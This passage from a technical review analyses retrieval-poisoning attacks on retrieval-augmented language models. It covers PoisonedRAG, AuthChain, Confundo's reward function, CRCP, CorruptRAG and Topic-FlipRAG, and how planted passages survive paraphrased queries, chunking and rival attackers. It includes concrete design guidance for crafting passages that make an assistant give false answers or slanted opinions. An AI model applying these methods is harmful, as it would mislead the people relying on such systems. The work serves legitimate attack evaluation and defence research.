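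The five-passage results can be used to estimate how often a single planted passage would be retrieved after rewording. On Natural Questions, an average of 83% of the passages planted for each query remained in the top five after rewording. A passage that ranks there alongside four other planted ones would also rank there without them, so a single passage would have been retrieved for at least 83% of the reworded queries. The same reasoning gives at least 70% on MS-MARCO and practically 100% on HotpotQA. With the original wording, Chang and colleagues measured retrieval rates for single PoisonedRAG passages on the same questions and corpora of 97% on Natural Questions, 93% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. Rewording would therefore lower a single passage's retrieval rate by at most about 14 percentage points on Natural Questions, 23 on MS-MARCO and almost none on HotpotQA.

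These limits apply to Contriever with passages stored whole and questions paraphrased by GPT-4. Under those conditions, retrieval failures alone could reduce a one-passage attack's success by at most about a quarter, much less than the drop Hu and colleagues report. Something else about their system or their paraphrases must have made rewording more damaging to the attack.

#### Chunking and the length of the passage

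Hu and colleagues suggest that chunking explains the poor results with exact wordings, and the arithmetic supports this for AuthChain. Its planted texts averaged 115 words in their re-test, or roughly 143 tokens by their estimate that 40 tokens is about 32 words. That is longer than a 128-token chunk, so the system had to split the average AuthChain text at least once, wherever it stood in the document.

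A shorter passage has a chance of escaping. If the chunks don't overlap and the passage starts at a random point, a passage of L tokens has L − 1 gaps where a cut could fall, and one gap in 128 is a cut. For lengths up to 129 tokens,

probability that a cut splits the passage = (L − 1) / 128

A 50-token passage would be split 38% of the time. If each chunk overlapped the next by half, every passage of up to 64 tokens would appear whole in at least one chunk. An AuthChain text of average length would still not fit.

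Chang and colleagues didn't cut their texts, but they tested the two main parts of the AuthChain passage separately, which gives a rough idea of how much a cut might lower the success rate. With Llama 3 8B, the supporting account alone succeeded on an average of 65% of questions across the three sets, the invented endorsement alone on 67%, and the two together on 80%. The endorsement alone also reached the top five much less often than the whole passage did: 68% of the time versus 91% on MS-MARCO, and 65% versus 94% on Natural Questions. If a chunk boundary separated the two parts and only one was retrieved, the success rate could plausibly fall by about 15 points. That is over half of the 26-point gap between the 80% average in Chang and colleagues' test and the 54% in the re-test.

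All of this concerns the exact wording. Explaining the further loss under paraphrasing requires assuming that fragments are also more sensitive to rewording than whole passages. This is plausible because a fragment may contain only some of the names in the question, along with unrelated sentences from the surrounding document, and so start with a smaller margin over the honest texts. A drop in similarity that leaves the whole passage in the results would then push the fragment out. But this is conjecture. A direct test would run the same attack with and without chunking, on both the original and the reworded questions, and check whether rewording causes a larger loss in the chunked system.

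#### The retriever and k

Both studies that found small losses used Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found exceptionally easy to attack. When Chang and colleagues replaced Contriever with BM25, the word-matching formula, AuthChain's success with GPT-3.5 on exact wordings fell from 90% to 79% on HotpotQA but rose from 74% to 83% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 84% on Natural Questions. They didn't repeat the rewording test with BM25, where synonyms would probably matter more.

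The choice of retriever hardly affected PoisonedRAG's success when the question stayed the same. Zou and colleagues tried Contriever, a version of it trained further on MS-MARCO, and ANCE, and black-box success stayed between 83% and 100%. Ranking by cosine similarity instead of the dot product changed black-box results by no more than two points. A passage that contains the query word for word scores well under almost any retriever, so differences between retrievers could stay hidden until the wording changes. The paraphrase test covered only the default Contriever with the dot product. It is reasonable to guess that bge-small is more sensitive to rewording, but none of these results test that.

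Reducing k from five to three makes a single planted passage harder to retrieve, because it has to outrank the third-best legitimate text instead of the fifth-best. Rewording the question would therefore hurt the attack more. But if the passage is still retrieved, the smaller k helps the attacker, because fewer legitimate texts are there to contradict it. Only the first effect depends on the wording.

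#### How many correct texts the passage has to compete with

AuthChain's success depends heavily on what else the generator reads. Chang and colleagues showed this with 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. They changed the answer in genuine documents to a false one, added the invented endorsement, and mixed these with documents that gave the correct answer. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the false answer 61% of the time on average. The average fell to 45% when two-thirds were correct and stayed there when three-quarters were. Without the endorsement, the average was 32% with half of the documents correct and 9% with three-quarters correct.

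In a system that retrieves three chunks, one planted chunk beside two correct ones corresponds to the two-thirds case, and 45% is not far from the 54% that Hu and colleagues measured, though the similarity could be a coincidence. The experiment used altered genuine documents instead of full AuthChain passages, and the re-test results don't include how many of the other retrieved chunks contained the right answer. If the Harry Potter corpus repeats its facts often, a reworded question could also bring in correct chunks that the original missed, and the attack would fail during generation even when its passage stayed in the top three. A retrieval rate wouldn't show that failure.

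*ToxicRAG* shows how much AuthChain's results can change even when the questions aren't reworded. Like Chang and colleagues' test, its comparison of attacks planted one passage per question, passed five texts to Llama 3 8B and used questions from the same three public sets. AuthChain succeeded on 83% of the Natural Questions items, 69% of HotpotQA and 53% of MS-MARCO, where Chang and colleagues had reported 76%, 85% and 79%. Several settings differed, including the retriever, the sample of questions and the scoring, which used a language model to judge whether the system had adopted the false claim and had not already given it before the attack. The corpora were also tiny for two of the sets. On Natural Questions the index held only 115 to 127 clean texts alongside 100 planted ones, and the lack of competing clean texts may be why AuthChain did better there than in Chang and colleagues' test.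 Since changes of this kind produced a 26-point gap on MS-MARCO, the 54% in the Harry Potter re-test needn't reflect a mistake by either team.

#### Whether the re-test ran the same attack

The results of a re-test also depend on how faithfully it reproduces the older methods. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG puts a copy of the question in every passage. Hu and colleagues' example of a PoisonedRAG passage lacks this copy, and they remark that PoisonedRAG, unlike most of the other methods, tends not to repeat the question. If they also left the copy out of their experiment, they tested something close to the claim-only passages, which did much worse than the full passages on two of the three question sets in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

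The printed example may be an excerpt, however, since the AuthChain passage in the same table has about 30 words and the reported average length is 115. If the PoisonedRAG passages did omit the question, their large loss under paraphrasing would also be harder to explain, because a passage that doesn't repeat the original wording would be less affected when the wording changes. There is no comparable sign that AuthChain's method was changed.

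The re-test used a system that was harder for AuthChain to attack even before anyone reworded a question. The average passage was too long for a chunk, and both the retriever and the amount of competing evidence can shift AuthChain's success by ten points or more. Only one set of results, from Hu and colleagues, supports the claim that rewording does extra damage in such a system. The mechanism is inferred, and differences between the two sets of paraphrases could account for part of the effect.

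### Paraphrases written by a model and questions typed by people

The largest unknown may be how closely the paraphrases resemble real queries. In the example from Zou and colleagues, the new question spells out "CEO", leaves "OpenAI" alone, and is still a complete, grammatical sentence that asks for the same thing in the same detail. A language model might rephrase the library question as "At what time does Marrow Hill library shut on Saturdays?" A resident might type "library sat closing" and omit the town because to them there is only one library. That query shares far less with a planted passage and also matches different council pages. A test built on the first kind of paraphrase could show the attack's success rate falling by a few points while the attack fails for much of the public.

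Real queries might also favour the attacker. Many people type short strings made up mostly of names, and a passage that repeats those names can score well on them, especially with a word-matching retriever. Without testing real wordings, we can't tell whether a model's paraphrases make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

These experiments also reword queries in what is probably the opposite direction from a real attack. Natural Questions and MS-MARCO contain questions that people typed into search engines, so the attacker in the experiment builds a passage around a person's wording, and the passage is then tested on a model's rewording. A real attacker would more likely start from wording that they or a model invented, then face queries written by people. The two cases needn't give the same loss, because a vague or misspelled query has a different threshold from a clear, correctly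 spelled one.

In the PoisonedRAG experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the false claims in the planted passages and, later, the paraphrased questions. If the model favors certain phrasings, it may use them in both, which would raise their similarity for reasons unrelated to how users word their questions. Having a different model or a person write the paraphrases would remove this possible advantage.

The average success rate doesn't show whether an attack's failures are concentrated in a few questions. Success on 87% of 500 reworded Natural Questions queries, five for each of 100 questions, means 65 failures. The attack could have failed on 13 questions under all five paraphrases, or on 65 questions under one paraphrase each. In the first case, success depends on the question and the wording hardly matters. In the second, almost two-thirds of the target questions have a wording that defeats the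 attack. Reporting the share of questions on which the attack succeeds under all five paraphrases, alongside the average, would distinguish the two cases. The average also gives each paraphrase equal weight, however many people would type it.

Finally, a paraphrase can change the question by accident. If a model drops a condition while rewording a HotpotQA question, the correct answer may change, and so may the chance that the generator gives the attacker's answer. Any resulting drop in attack success would be wrongly attributed to the wording. Measuring how often the system answers the paraphrases correctly with no planted passages in the corpus would help to catch this, because lower accuracy than on the original questions would show that the paraphrases are harder or different questions. The paraphrase results above include only the attack's success.

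A researcher could test an existing attack against real wordings by taking several logged queries that ask for the same fact, building the passages from one of them, and running the rest against the same corpus and retriever. The researcher would then run model-written paraphrases of the starting query in the same setup. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much paraphrase tests understate or overstate the effect of rewording. Running both tests with and without chunking would also show whether AuthChain's apparent robustness came from mild paraphrases or from storing its passages whole.

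## Passages written for several rewordings and tested on unseen ones

An attacker who expects users to reword a question can fit the passage to several wordings at once. In the library example, the attacker has a language model write ten ways of asking when Marrow Hill library closes on Saturdays, then adjusts the passage until the retriever ranks it highly and the generator answers "noon" for all ten. Because the attacker fitted the passage to those ten wordings, success on them is weak evidence that it will work on others. A fair test scores the passage on paraphrases the attacker did not use when adjusting it.

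Three groups published work built on this idea in 2026, but only one describes a test that keeps the paraphrases used to write the passages separate from those used to evaluate them.

### Seven attacks with five paraphrases to build on and five to test

Chen and colleagues used PoisonArena, their benchmark for comparing poisoning attacks, to test passages written for several rewordings of a question on rewordings the attacks had not seen. They took 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o write ten new paraphrases of each. The attacks could use five of the ten, and the other five served as test queries. Each attack planted five passages per question. The system used Contriever to retrieve five texts and Llama 3 8B to write the answer.

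The benchmark includes GASLITE, which aims a passage at the centre of a group of queries, and both versions of PoisonedRAG. It also includes CorpusPoison and AdvDecoding. According to *Needle-in-RAG*, CorpusPoison replaces parts of a passage until its embedding is close to many queries at once, and AdvDecoding writes readable text while optimising it both for retrieval and for its effect on the generator. The benchmark's other attacks include ContentPoison, which queries a language model repeatedly while building a passage, and GARAG, which alters existing documents.

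Chen and colleagues had to adapt some of these. CorpusPoison's passages carried no false claim, so they added the wrong answer. GARAG isn't designed to produce a chosen answer, so they credited it with any wrong answer that didn't belong to another attacker and that the generator hadn't made up itself. ContentPoison would have needed about 768 hours on one graphics processor for all 100 questions, so they ran it on only 20.

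The table compares these results with those of the same attacks built for and tested on the exact question. Chen and colleagues measure retrieval with the F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. With five texts planted and five retrieved, the two shares are equal, so F1 is the share of the top five texts that are planted.

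| Attack | Success, exact wording | Success, unseen paraphrases | Planted share of top five, exact | Planted share, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 87% | 98% | 96% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 42% | 99% | 99% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 33% | 85% | 85% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
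| GARAG | 7% | 4% | 63% | 54% |

Success fell by about five points on average. The largest drop, 12 points for ContentPoison, was measured on 20 questions. The changes of one to three points are too small to interpret because Chen and colleagues' automatic scores differed from their manual scores by up to six points on Natural Questions.

Retrieval barely changed for the first five attacks, yet the success rate fell by seven points for AdvDecoding and eight for CorpusPoison. The generator received about as many planted texts as before but gave the false answer less often, as it did on HotpotQA when Zou and colleagues reworded the questions. As in that case, a passage may persuade the generator partly by echoing the question, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

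Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten retrieved texts and still five planted ones. GASLITE's success rate was 75% on exact wordings and 73% on unseen paraphrases, and black-box PoisonedRAG's was 67% and 60%. White-box PoisonedRAG's rose from 54% on exact wordings to 81% on unseen paraphrases, although its passages were retrieved equally often in both cases. The 54% looks odd because it is 30 points below the same attack's success rate with five retrieved texts. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, and it is a reason to give little weight to white-box PoisonedRAG's three-point gain in the table.

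#### What the comparison leaves out

The two success columns show how much an attack's success drops when the attacker has prepared for several wordings but the user's exact wording is not one of them. Measuring how much that preparation helps would require a third condition that tests passages built only from the original question on the same unseen paraphrases.

Other studies give a rough idea of how attacks perform when the attacker has no query variants. When Zou and colleagues reworded Natural Questions items without giving the attacker any variants, black-box PoisonedRAG lost ten points and the white-box version lost four. In PoisonArena, the black-box version lost one point and the white-box version gained three. These results are consistent with variants helping, but the studies used different generators, questions and paraphrases.

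Gadey and colleagues built each planted code snippet for one wording of a programming request, then paraphrased all the requests and left the snippets unchanged. The average similarity between request and snippet fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but all 85 snippets stayed in the top three, and the number of successful attacks fell only from 79 to 78. Since this attack lost so little without preparing for any variants, a small loss in PoisonArena isn't necessarily the result of building on five wordings.

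The held-out paraphrases were also similar to the ones used to build the passages. GPT-4o wrote all ten, after Chen and colleagues gave it the question and the correct answer and asked for as many varied forms as possible. The example in their instructions starts from "who is the girl ray in star wars?", and every rewording corrects the spelling to "Rey". An attacker who builds passages from five tidy questions and is tested on five more from the same source has an easier task than one who has to match the queries people type.

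Chen and colleagues also don't specify how each attack used its five paraphrases. Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the question into the passage, so its five passages could each have copied a different paraphrase or all copied the same one. If we knew which, the result would be evidence about whether an attacker should write one passage per wording.

### What changes when several attackers compete

In PoisonArena's main experiment, two to seven attackers target the same question, each with its own wrong answer and its own five passages. The attackers don't know about each other. An attacker wins a round if its answer appears in the system's output, so a reply that includes two false answers has two winners. Chen and colleagues rotated the wrong answers among the attackers so that none benefited from an easier one. They ran these competitions on exact wordings and again on unseen paraphrases.

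| Attack | Rounds won, exact wording | Rounds won, unseen paraphrases | Share of top five, exact | Share of top five, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 57.7% | 49.5% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 12.3% | 7.3% | 17.7% | 12.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 7.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 22.7% |
| AdvDecoding | 10.6% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| CorpusPoison | 6.2% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
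| ContentPoison | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| GARAG | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

White-box PoisonedRAG had the highest success rate of the seven attacks on unseen paraphrases when it was the only attack. When attacks competed, it won 7.3% of its rounds, less than the simpler black-box version, which it had outperformed on exact wordings.

The competition shows differences in margin that the single-attacker test hides. When one attacker plants five passages and Contriever retrieves five texts, the passages only have to outrank honest texts. Most of these attacks do that easily for any wording, with retrieval near 100%, so a loss of similarity has no visible effect. With seven attackers, 35 planted passages compete for five places. Each passage must then outrank other attackers' passages too, and a small loss of similarity can drop it out of the top five.

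Under competition, the white-box version took a larger share of the top five than the black-box version on exact queries (17.7% against 10.3%) but a smaller share on unseen paraphrases (12.8% against 22.7%). The white-box version tunes its passages to the retriever's embeddings of the queries it has, and it seems to have overfit the five paraphrases used to build them. Running the competition on those five paraphrases as well would test this. Tuning alone can't be the cause, because GASLITE also tunes its passages to the retriever and kept almost every place.

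Chen and colleagues summarise the competitions with a coefficient θ for each attack, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches:

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

On exact wordings, white-box PoisonedRAG has a coefficient (θ) of 0.11 and the black-box version has −0.23, so the white-box version has a 58% chance of winning a direct contest. On unseen paraphrases, the coefficients are −0.15 and 0.24, and the white-box version's chance falls to 40%. Chen and colleagues plotted the coefficients and win rates round by round, and conclude from both plots that the black-box version does exceptionally well on paraphrases. Its final coefficient is second to GASLITE's 2.41. The ranking is more reliable than the coefficients, because the simulation stops once the order of the attacks has been stable for a set number of rounds, when the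 coefficients may still be changing.

They also point out that AdvDecoding beats white-box PoisonedRAG when attacks compete, even though its success rate is more than 40 points lower when each attacks alone. On paraphrases, its lead is only 0.4 points (7.7% of rounds against 7.3%), which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

These contests have limited relevance to ordinary attacks, since an ordinary question is unlikely to attract seven rival attackers. But a corpus with many good, relevant documents also raises the threshold for retrieval. The competition results suggest that in such a corpus, attacks that look equally tolerant of rewording in the single-attacker test could differ greatly.

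### Confundo, a model trained to write for several wordings

PoisonArena's attacks mostly optimise each passage separately. For their attack, Confundo, Hu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a very small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, to write the passages. The model writes several passages for a target question, a formula gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes passages like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training includes no examples of good passages, so what the model learns depends entirely on the reward.

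For a passage p and a target question q, the reward is

R = S(p, q) + A(p, q) + average over q′ in V(q) of [ S(p, q′) + A(p, q′) ] + F(p)

S estimates how well the passage will be retrieved, A scores whether it produces the wrong answer, F rewards fluent text, and V(q) is a small set of paraphrases of q written by another language model.

The retrieval score S has two parts, one for each main type of retriever. The first imitates BM25 by adding f/(f + K) for each word in the query, where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage and K grows with the passage's length. For an eight-word question and a 32-word passage, K is about 2.2, so the first occurrence of a word adds 0.31 and a second adds 0.16. Confundo's version leaves out BM25's extra weight for rare words, because the attacker can't read the corpus to find out which words are rare, so "the" counts as much as "Marrow".

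The second part is the average cosine similarity between passage and query under three public embedding models (bge-small, MiniLM and Contriever). The attacker doesn't know which retriever the target system uses, so averaging discourages passages that suit only one model.

To compute the answer score A, a surrogate generator, another copy of Qwen3 0.6B that is kept frozen during training, receives the question with the planted passage as the only retrieved text. A is 1 if the response contains the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. This uses the generation condition of Zou and colleagues as a training signal, and it has the same limitation, since the generator sees no unpoisoned text that could contradict the passage.

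The term that averages over V(q) applies both scores to the paraphrases. A passage that produces the wrong answer for the original question and four of five paraphrases scores 1 on the original and 0.8 on the paraphrases. Because the paraphrase scores are averaged, the original has about half the weight and each of the five paraphrases about a tenth. These weights are approximate because Hu and colleagues rescale the parts of the reward to similar sizes before adding them. They also don't reflect how often people use each wording, so an attacker who guessed the common phrasing wrongly would put about half the weight on a query that few people type.

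Hu and colleagues also train the model to write passages that still work when chunking splits them and only one piece is retrieved. They cut each passage at a random point, compute the reward for both pieces and use the higher one.

#### The result and the settings behind it

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo in the same system as the older attacks (128-token chunks, the top three retrieved, and Llama 3 8B as the generator). They planted one text of at most 40 tokens, about 32 words, for each question. On the Harry Potter questions, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time on the exact wording and about 81% or 82% of the time on paraphrases, a much smaller drop than for the older attacks.

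This setting is much harder than PoisonArena's. One short passage has to reach the top three and then outweigh up to two unpoisoned chunks, whereas PoisonArena's attackers can fill all five places. A loss of only six or seven points in this setting is therefore better evidence that an attack tolerates rewording than a similar loss in PoisonArena.

The attack also benefited from being tested on bge-small, one of the three models that scored passages during training. Hu and colleagues report near-perfect retrieval with three other search methods, including BM25, but they don't test those methods on paraphrased questions. They also don't state how many paraphrases the model trained on, how many they tested, or which model wrote the test set. They write that training on several equivalent queries generalises well to unseen variants, but they don't describe the split, so it's unclear how different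 the unseen variants were.

Length may explain part of Confundo's advantage over older attacks. If chunk boundaries fall at random, as in the earlier calculation, a 40-token passage has a 39 in 128, or 30%, chance of being cut. The average AuthChain passage was longer than a chunk, so it was always cut. If fragments start with smaller margins, as the earlier comparison of AuthChain results suggested, rewording the query would hurt a short passage less, even if the passage wasn't written with paraphrases in mind.

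Hu and colleagues also tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on. When they trained it on part of NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, its success rate was 83% on the training questions and 74% on the others. A model trained on the Harry Potter questions reached 78% on those same unseen NewsQA questions. So the model learned a general way of writing such passages and could write one for a new question without needing paraphrases of it. The test didn't measure whether passages for new questions also withstand rewording.

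#### Does the ablation isolate the paraphrase term?

An ablation study removes one part of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. Hu and colleagues report four.

| Version of Confundo | Passage retrieved | Success, Qwen3 8B | Success, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without retrieval optimisation | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| Without generation optimisation | 5% | 9% | 6% |
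| Without stealthiness optimisation | 93% | 77% | 72% |
| Without "pipeline optimization" | 91% | 62% | 59% |

No row is labelled as the paraphrase term. The only candidate is "pipeline optimization", which the paper doesn't define. Hu and colleagues use "pipeline" mainly for the steps that cut and index documents, so the row probably removes the training for chunking. The results fit that reading, since retrieval stays at 91% while success drops by 26 to 29 points, as it would if the system often retrieved a fragment without the false claim. The row could also remove chunking and paraphrase training together, because the paper presents both under robustness.

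Even if the ablation did remove the paraphrase term, it would not measure how much the term helps with reworded queries. The complete version's 88% matches the result for exact wordings, so the tests almost certainly used exact wordings. The term could make a large difference on paraphrases even if it made none in those tests.

The parts of the reward also interact. Removing the answer score cut retrieval from 100% to 5%, even though the retrieval score was still in place, apparently because training drifted towards fluent text that had little to do with the question. The effect of removing a term therefore isn't the same as that term's own contribution. To find out what the paraphrase term adds, one would train two models that differ only in that term and test both on the same unseen paraphrases.

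### CRCP's untested multi-query objective

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, propose a third attack, called CRCP, for systems that cut documents into chunks and then rerank them. The core of the method is a score for one query:

L(q) = λ₁ · retrieval + λ₂ · reranking + λ₃ · coherence − λ₄ · boundary

The first two terms measure how highly the retriever and the reranker score the planted chunks. The third measures how close the words in a chunk are in meaning to the query, and the fourth penalises a chunk whose retrieval score changes when its boundaries shift. The default weights are 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3. To cope with rewording, Nie and colleagues average this score over a set of queries Q:

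L(multi) = average over q in Q of L(q)

Unlike Confundo's reward, this gives every wording equal weight and treats none as the original. They describe Q as a set of target queries in one place and as variants of a query in another. Their algorithm takes many queries but only one target answer, which makes sense if all the queries mean the same thing.

The paper states that the averaging encourages passages to work for paraphrased queries, but it includes no experiment with paraphrases. The ablation removes the reranking, coherence and boundary terms, but not the averaging. The effect of the multi-query objective is therefore unmeasured, and the paper's high success rates are for the target queries themselves.

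Attack success can depend heavily on the rest of the system. With GPT-4o as the generator on Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 88% of the time when the system only retrieved whole passages, and 13% when it also chunked and reranked. CRCP succeeded 93% and 92% of the time in the same two settings. Some of the supporting evidence is less secure, because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, removing the coherence term lowers success by 19 points and removing the boundary term lowers it by 11. In the table, success falls from 92% to 43% without the coherence term and to 61% without the boundary term, which are drops of 49 and 31 points.

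Nie and colleagues tested something relevant to the earlier guess about fragments by comparing the retriever's similarity score for a whole planted document with the score of its best chunk. With 128-character chunks, the median PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of its score, against 81% for CRCP. A chunk that has already lost that much would have little margin for a change of wording. But these chunks are only about 20 words long, much shorter than the 128-token chunks in the Confundo tests. The 32% is also surprisingly low for an attack that copies the question, because a 128-character chunk could often hold the whole copy.

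### How many paraphrases, and how many passages

PoisonArena gives each attack five paraphrases, Confundo uses an unstated small number, and neither study varies it. The centroid arithmetic from earlier gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that the n paraphrases used for building have a cosine similarity of r with each other, and that an unseen paraphrase also has a similarity of r with each of them. The ideal passage points towards their centroid c, and its average similarity to the paraphrases used for building is |c|, the length calculated earlier. The unseen paraphrase has a dot product of r with every one of them, and so also with their average. Its similarity to the passage is therefore r/|c|. With r = 0.85, as before:

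| Paraphrases used for building | Similarity to those paraphrases | Similarity to an unseen one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Very many | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Writing a passage for five paraphrases achieves over three-quarters of the possible gain on unseen wordings, and going from five to ten adds less than 0.01. The difference in the last column measures overfitting and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If this is right, five was a sensible choice for PoisonArena, and a test with 50 would have given similar results.

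The calculation assumes that users' wordings resemble the attacker's paraphrases as much as the paraphrases resemble each other. Suppose the paraphrases have a similarity of 0.85 to each other but only 0.60 to users' queries. The ideal passage then has a similarity of 0.60 to a user's query if the attacker uses one paraphrase, 0.64 with five, and at most 0.65 however many are used. More paraphrases from the same model help little because they move the passage toward the centre of the paraphrases rather than the centre of the users' queries. A handful of real queries would probably help the attacker more than a hundred invented ones.

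The same arithmetic applies to the earlier choice between one passage per wording and several aimed at the centre. With five paraphrases and r = 0.85, a passage aimed at one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.85 to an unseen wording, while a central passage has 0.91. If the threshold is 0.88, only the central passages reach the top-k. But users sometimes type something very close to a prepared wording. If the unseen query has a similarity of 0.97 to one paraphrase and 0.85 to the other four, the passage written for that paraphrase scores 0.97 and a central one scores 0.93. Specific passages then do better if the threshold is between 0.93 and 0.97, though only one of them reaches the top-k.

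None of the three studies compares the two options. PoisonArena's results suggest that the choice makes little difference for a lone attacker on an easy retriever, since black-box PoisonedRAG filled almost all of the top five places for unseen paraphrases. When Chen and colleagues had attackers compete and raised the number of passages each planted from one to five, only GASLITE improved. The other attacks did worse because better-ranked passages from rival attackers took the places. Hu and colleagues found that planting several different Confundo texts for a question, instead of one, improved success only slightly.

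*CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of the poisoned passages, not of the questions. Several language models write and rewrite five differently phrased passages for each question. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the generator and five retrieved texts, this mixture succeeded 92% of the time, against 51% to 62% when a single model wrote all the passages. In most cases the single-model passages took almost as many places in the search results, so the gain came mainly from persuading GPT-4o. With three other generators the difference mostly disappeared, at 86% to 97% for a single model and 94% to 97% for the mixture. Li and colleagues selected the passages by their similarity to the exact question, so all five can be close to that one wording, and they were never fitted to others.

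## Passages meant to cover a whole topic

The attacks described so far target one question, in one or more wordings, so every query they prepare for has the same correct answer. An attacker might instead want to influence the answers to every question residents ask about Marrow Hill library, such as when it closes, what it charges for late books and whether the council should keep it open. No single wrong answer fits all of these. The attacker needs an effect that carries across questions, such as a false fact with several consequences, an opinion that biases every answer, or a fixed output given whatever the question. Researchers have tried all three, but they measure success in different ways, so their scores can't be compared directly.

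### A false answer restated as knowledge

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* goes only slightly beyond targeting a single question. Its attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage per question. The attacker knows the correct answer but can't see the corpus, the retriever or the generator. Each passage opens with an exact copy of the question. In CorruptRAG-AS, the version tied to the question, a fixed template then dismisses the correct answer and gives the wrong one. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites that template into about 30 words of full sentences that present the false claim as knowledge.

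The rewriting addresses a limit that the researchers see in the template. Their example is the question "What century do we live in?", with "the 19th century" as the attacker's answer. They argue that a passage that merely pairs the two won't affect "Are we living in the 19th century?", where the attacker would want "yes", but that a passage claiming we live in the 19th century might. Likewise, a statement that Marrow Hill library shuts at noon on Saturdays could lead the assistant to tell a resident not to come at two.

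That is a reasonable argument, but the experiments don't test it. They compare the two versions only on the target questions, 100 from each of the three usual sets, with Contriever retrieving five texts and four OpenAI models as generators. Averaged over the 12 combinations of question set and generator, success was 91.6% for AS and 91.9% for AK. AS did better in seven and AK in five, and the gap was never more than five points. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, for example, AS reached 97% and AK 95%. Writing the claim as general knowledge therefore doesn't lower the attack's success rate on the original question, but whether it raises the rate on related questions is unknown.

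When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the target questions, AS lost 6 points on Natural Questions, 3 on HotpotQA and 18 on MS-MARCO, and AK lost 5, 1 and 17. The losses are probably similar because both versions rely on the same copied question to be retrieved. On MS-MARCO, the share of queries that retrieved the planted passage fell from 95% to 82% for AS and from 99% to 88% for AK. A related question will usually be further from the copied one than a paraphrase is, so AK's wider claim may often fail to reach the generator.

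A direct test would list the consequences of each false claim, ask about them, and count the answers that follow from the claim. Many of these answers would be "yes" or "no", which need careful scoring because a simple text match finds "no" inside "I do not know". The researchers already used a language model to judge answers for this reason.

### Opinions on a contested subject

An attacker can push an opinion across many questions more easily than a fact, because the answers can all lean the same way without sharing any content. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked contested questions one at a time, such as "Should abortion be legal?", by altering a few documents that already took the attacker's side so that the retriever would rank them higher. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a set of questions on one subject.

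GPT-4o wrote 40 questions that a user might ask about each of more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on both sides of debated issues. After near-duplicates were removed, questions on the same topic had an average similarity of about 0.7. For example, one question on the topic "Is Binge-Watching Good for You?" is whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing.

The attacker alters five documents per topic. To make the test harder, Gong and colleagues chose the five that took the attacker's side but were least relevant to the questions. A language model edits each document by up to 20% so that it touches on the points the questions raise. An optimisation then adds ten tokens, chosen with gradients from a public ranking model. The attacker cannot see the target system's internals but has the list of questions used in the test. The results are therefore little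 evidence of how well the attack works on questions about the topic that the attacker did not foresee.

To measure success, a large language model classifies each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). The average stance variation over a topic's n questions is

ASV = (1/n) · Σᵢ | sᵢ(attacked) − sᵢ(original) |

where s is the classified stance. The measure can run from 0 to 2. Because it uses absolute differences, it counts an answer that moves away from the attacker's position as fully as one that moves towards it. It also isn't zero when nobody attacks, since the generators ran with some randomness and gave different answers from one run to the next. The table gives the values with Contriever as the retriever. "Against" and "in favour" are the stances that the attacker wanted.

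| | Qwen2.5, against | Qwen2.5, in favour | Llama 3.1, against | Llama 3.1, in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Gong and colleagues subtract the clean value from the attacked one, which leaves about 0.25 for their attack. This difference would result if a quarter of the answers moved by one step, say from neutral to supporting, or if an eighth reversed completely, with the rest unchanged. The subtraction is only a rough correction, because an attack that pushes answers steadily in one direction may also suppress some of the random variation.

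The 0.25 figure does not mean that 25% of attacks succeeded. In the library example, "noon" is false and anyone can check it, but an answer that stresses the relaxing side of binge-watching can do so without any false statements. Any harm would come from what it leaves out.

The adapted version of PoisonedRAG put one randomly chosen question from the list at the start of each document. This raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14 over the clean value, roughly half the increase Topic-FlipRAG achieved. So a passage tied to one question has some effect on neighbouring questions when the questions are this similar.

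The attack lost some of its strength when the target system used a different retriever from the model that supplied the gradients. Gong and colleagues measured how much the attack increased the share of texts taking the attacker's side among the three passed to the generator.

| Retriever | Rise, attacker against | Rise, attacker in favour |
|---|---|---|
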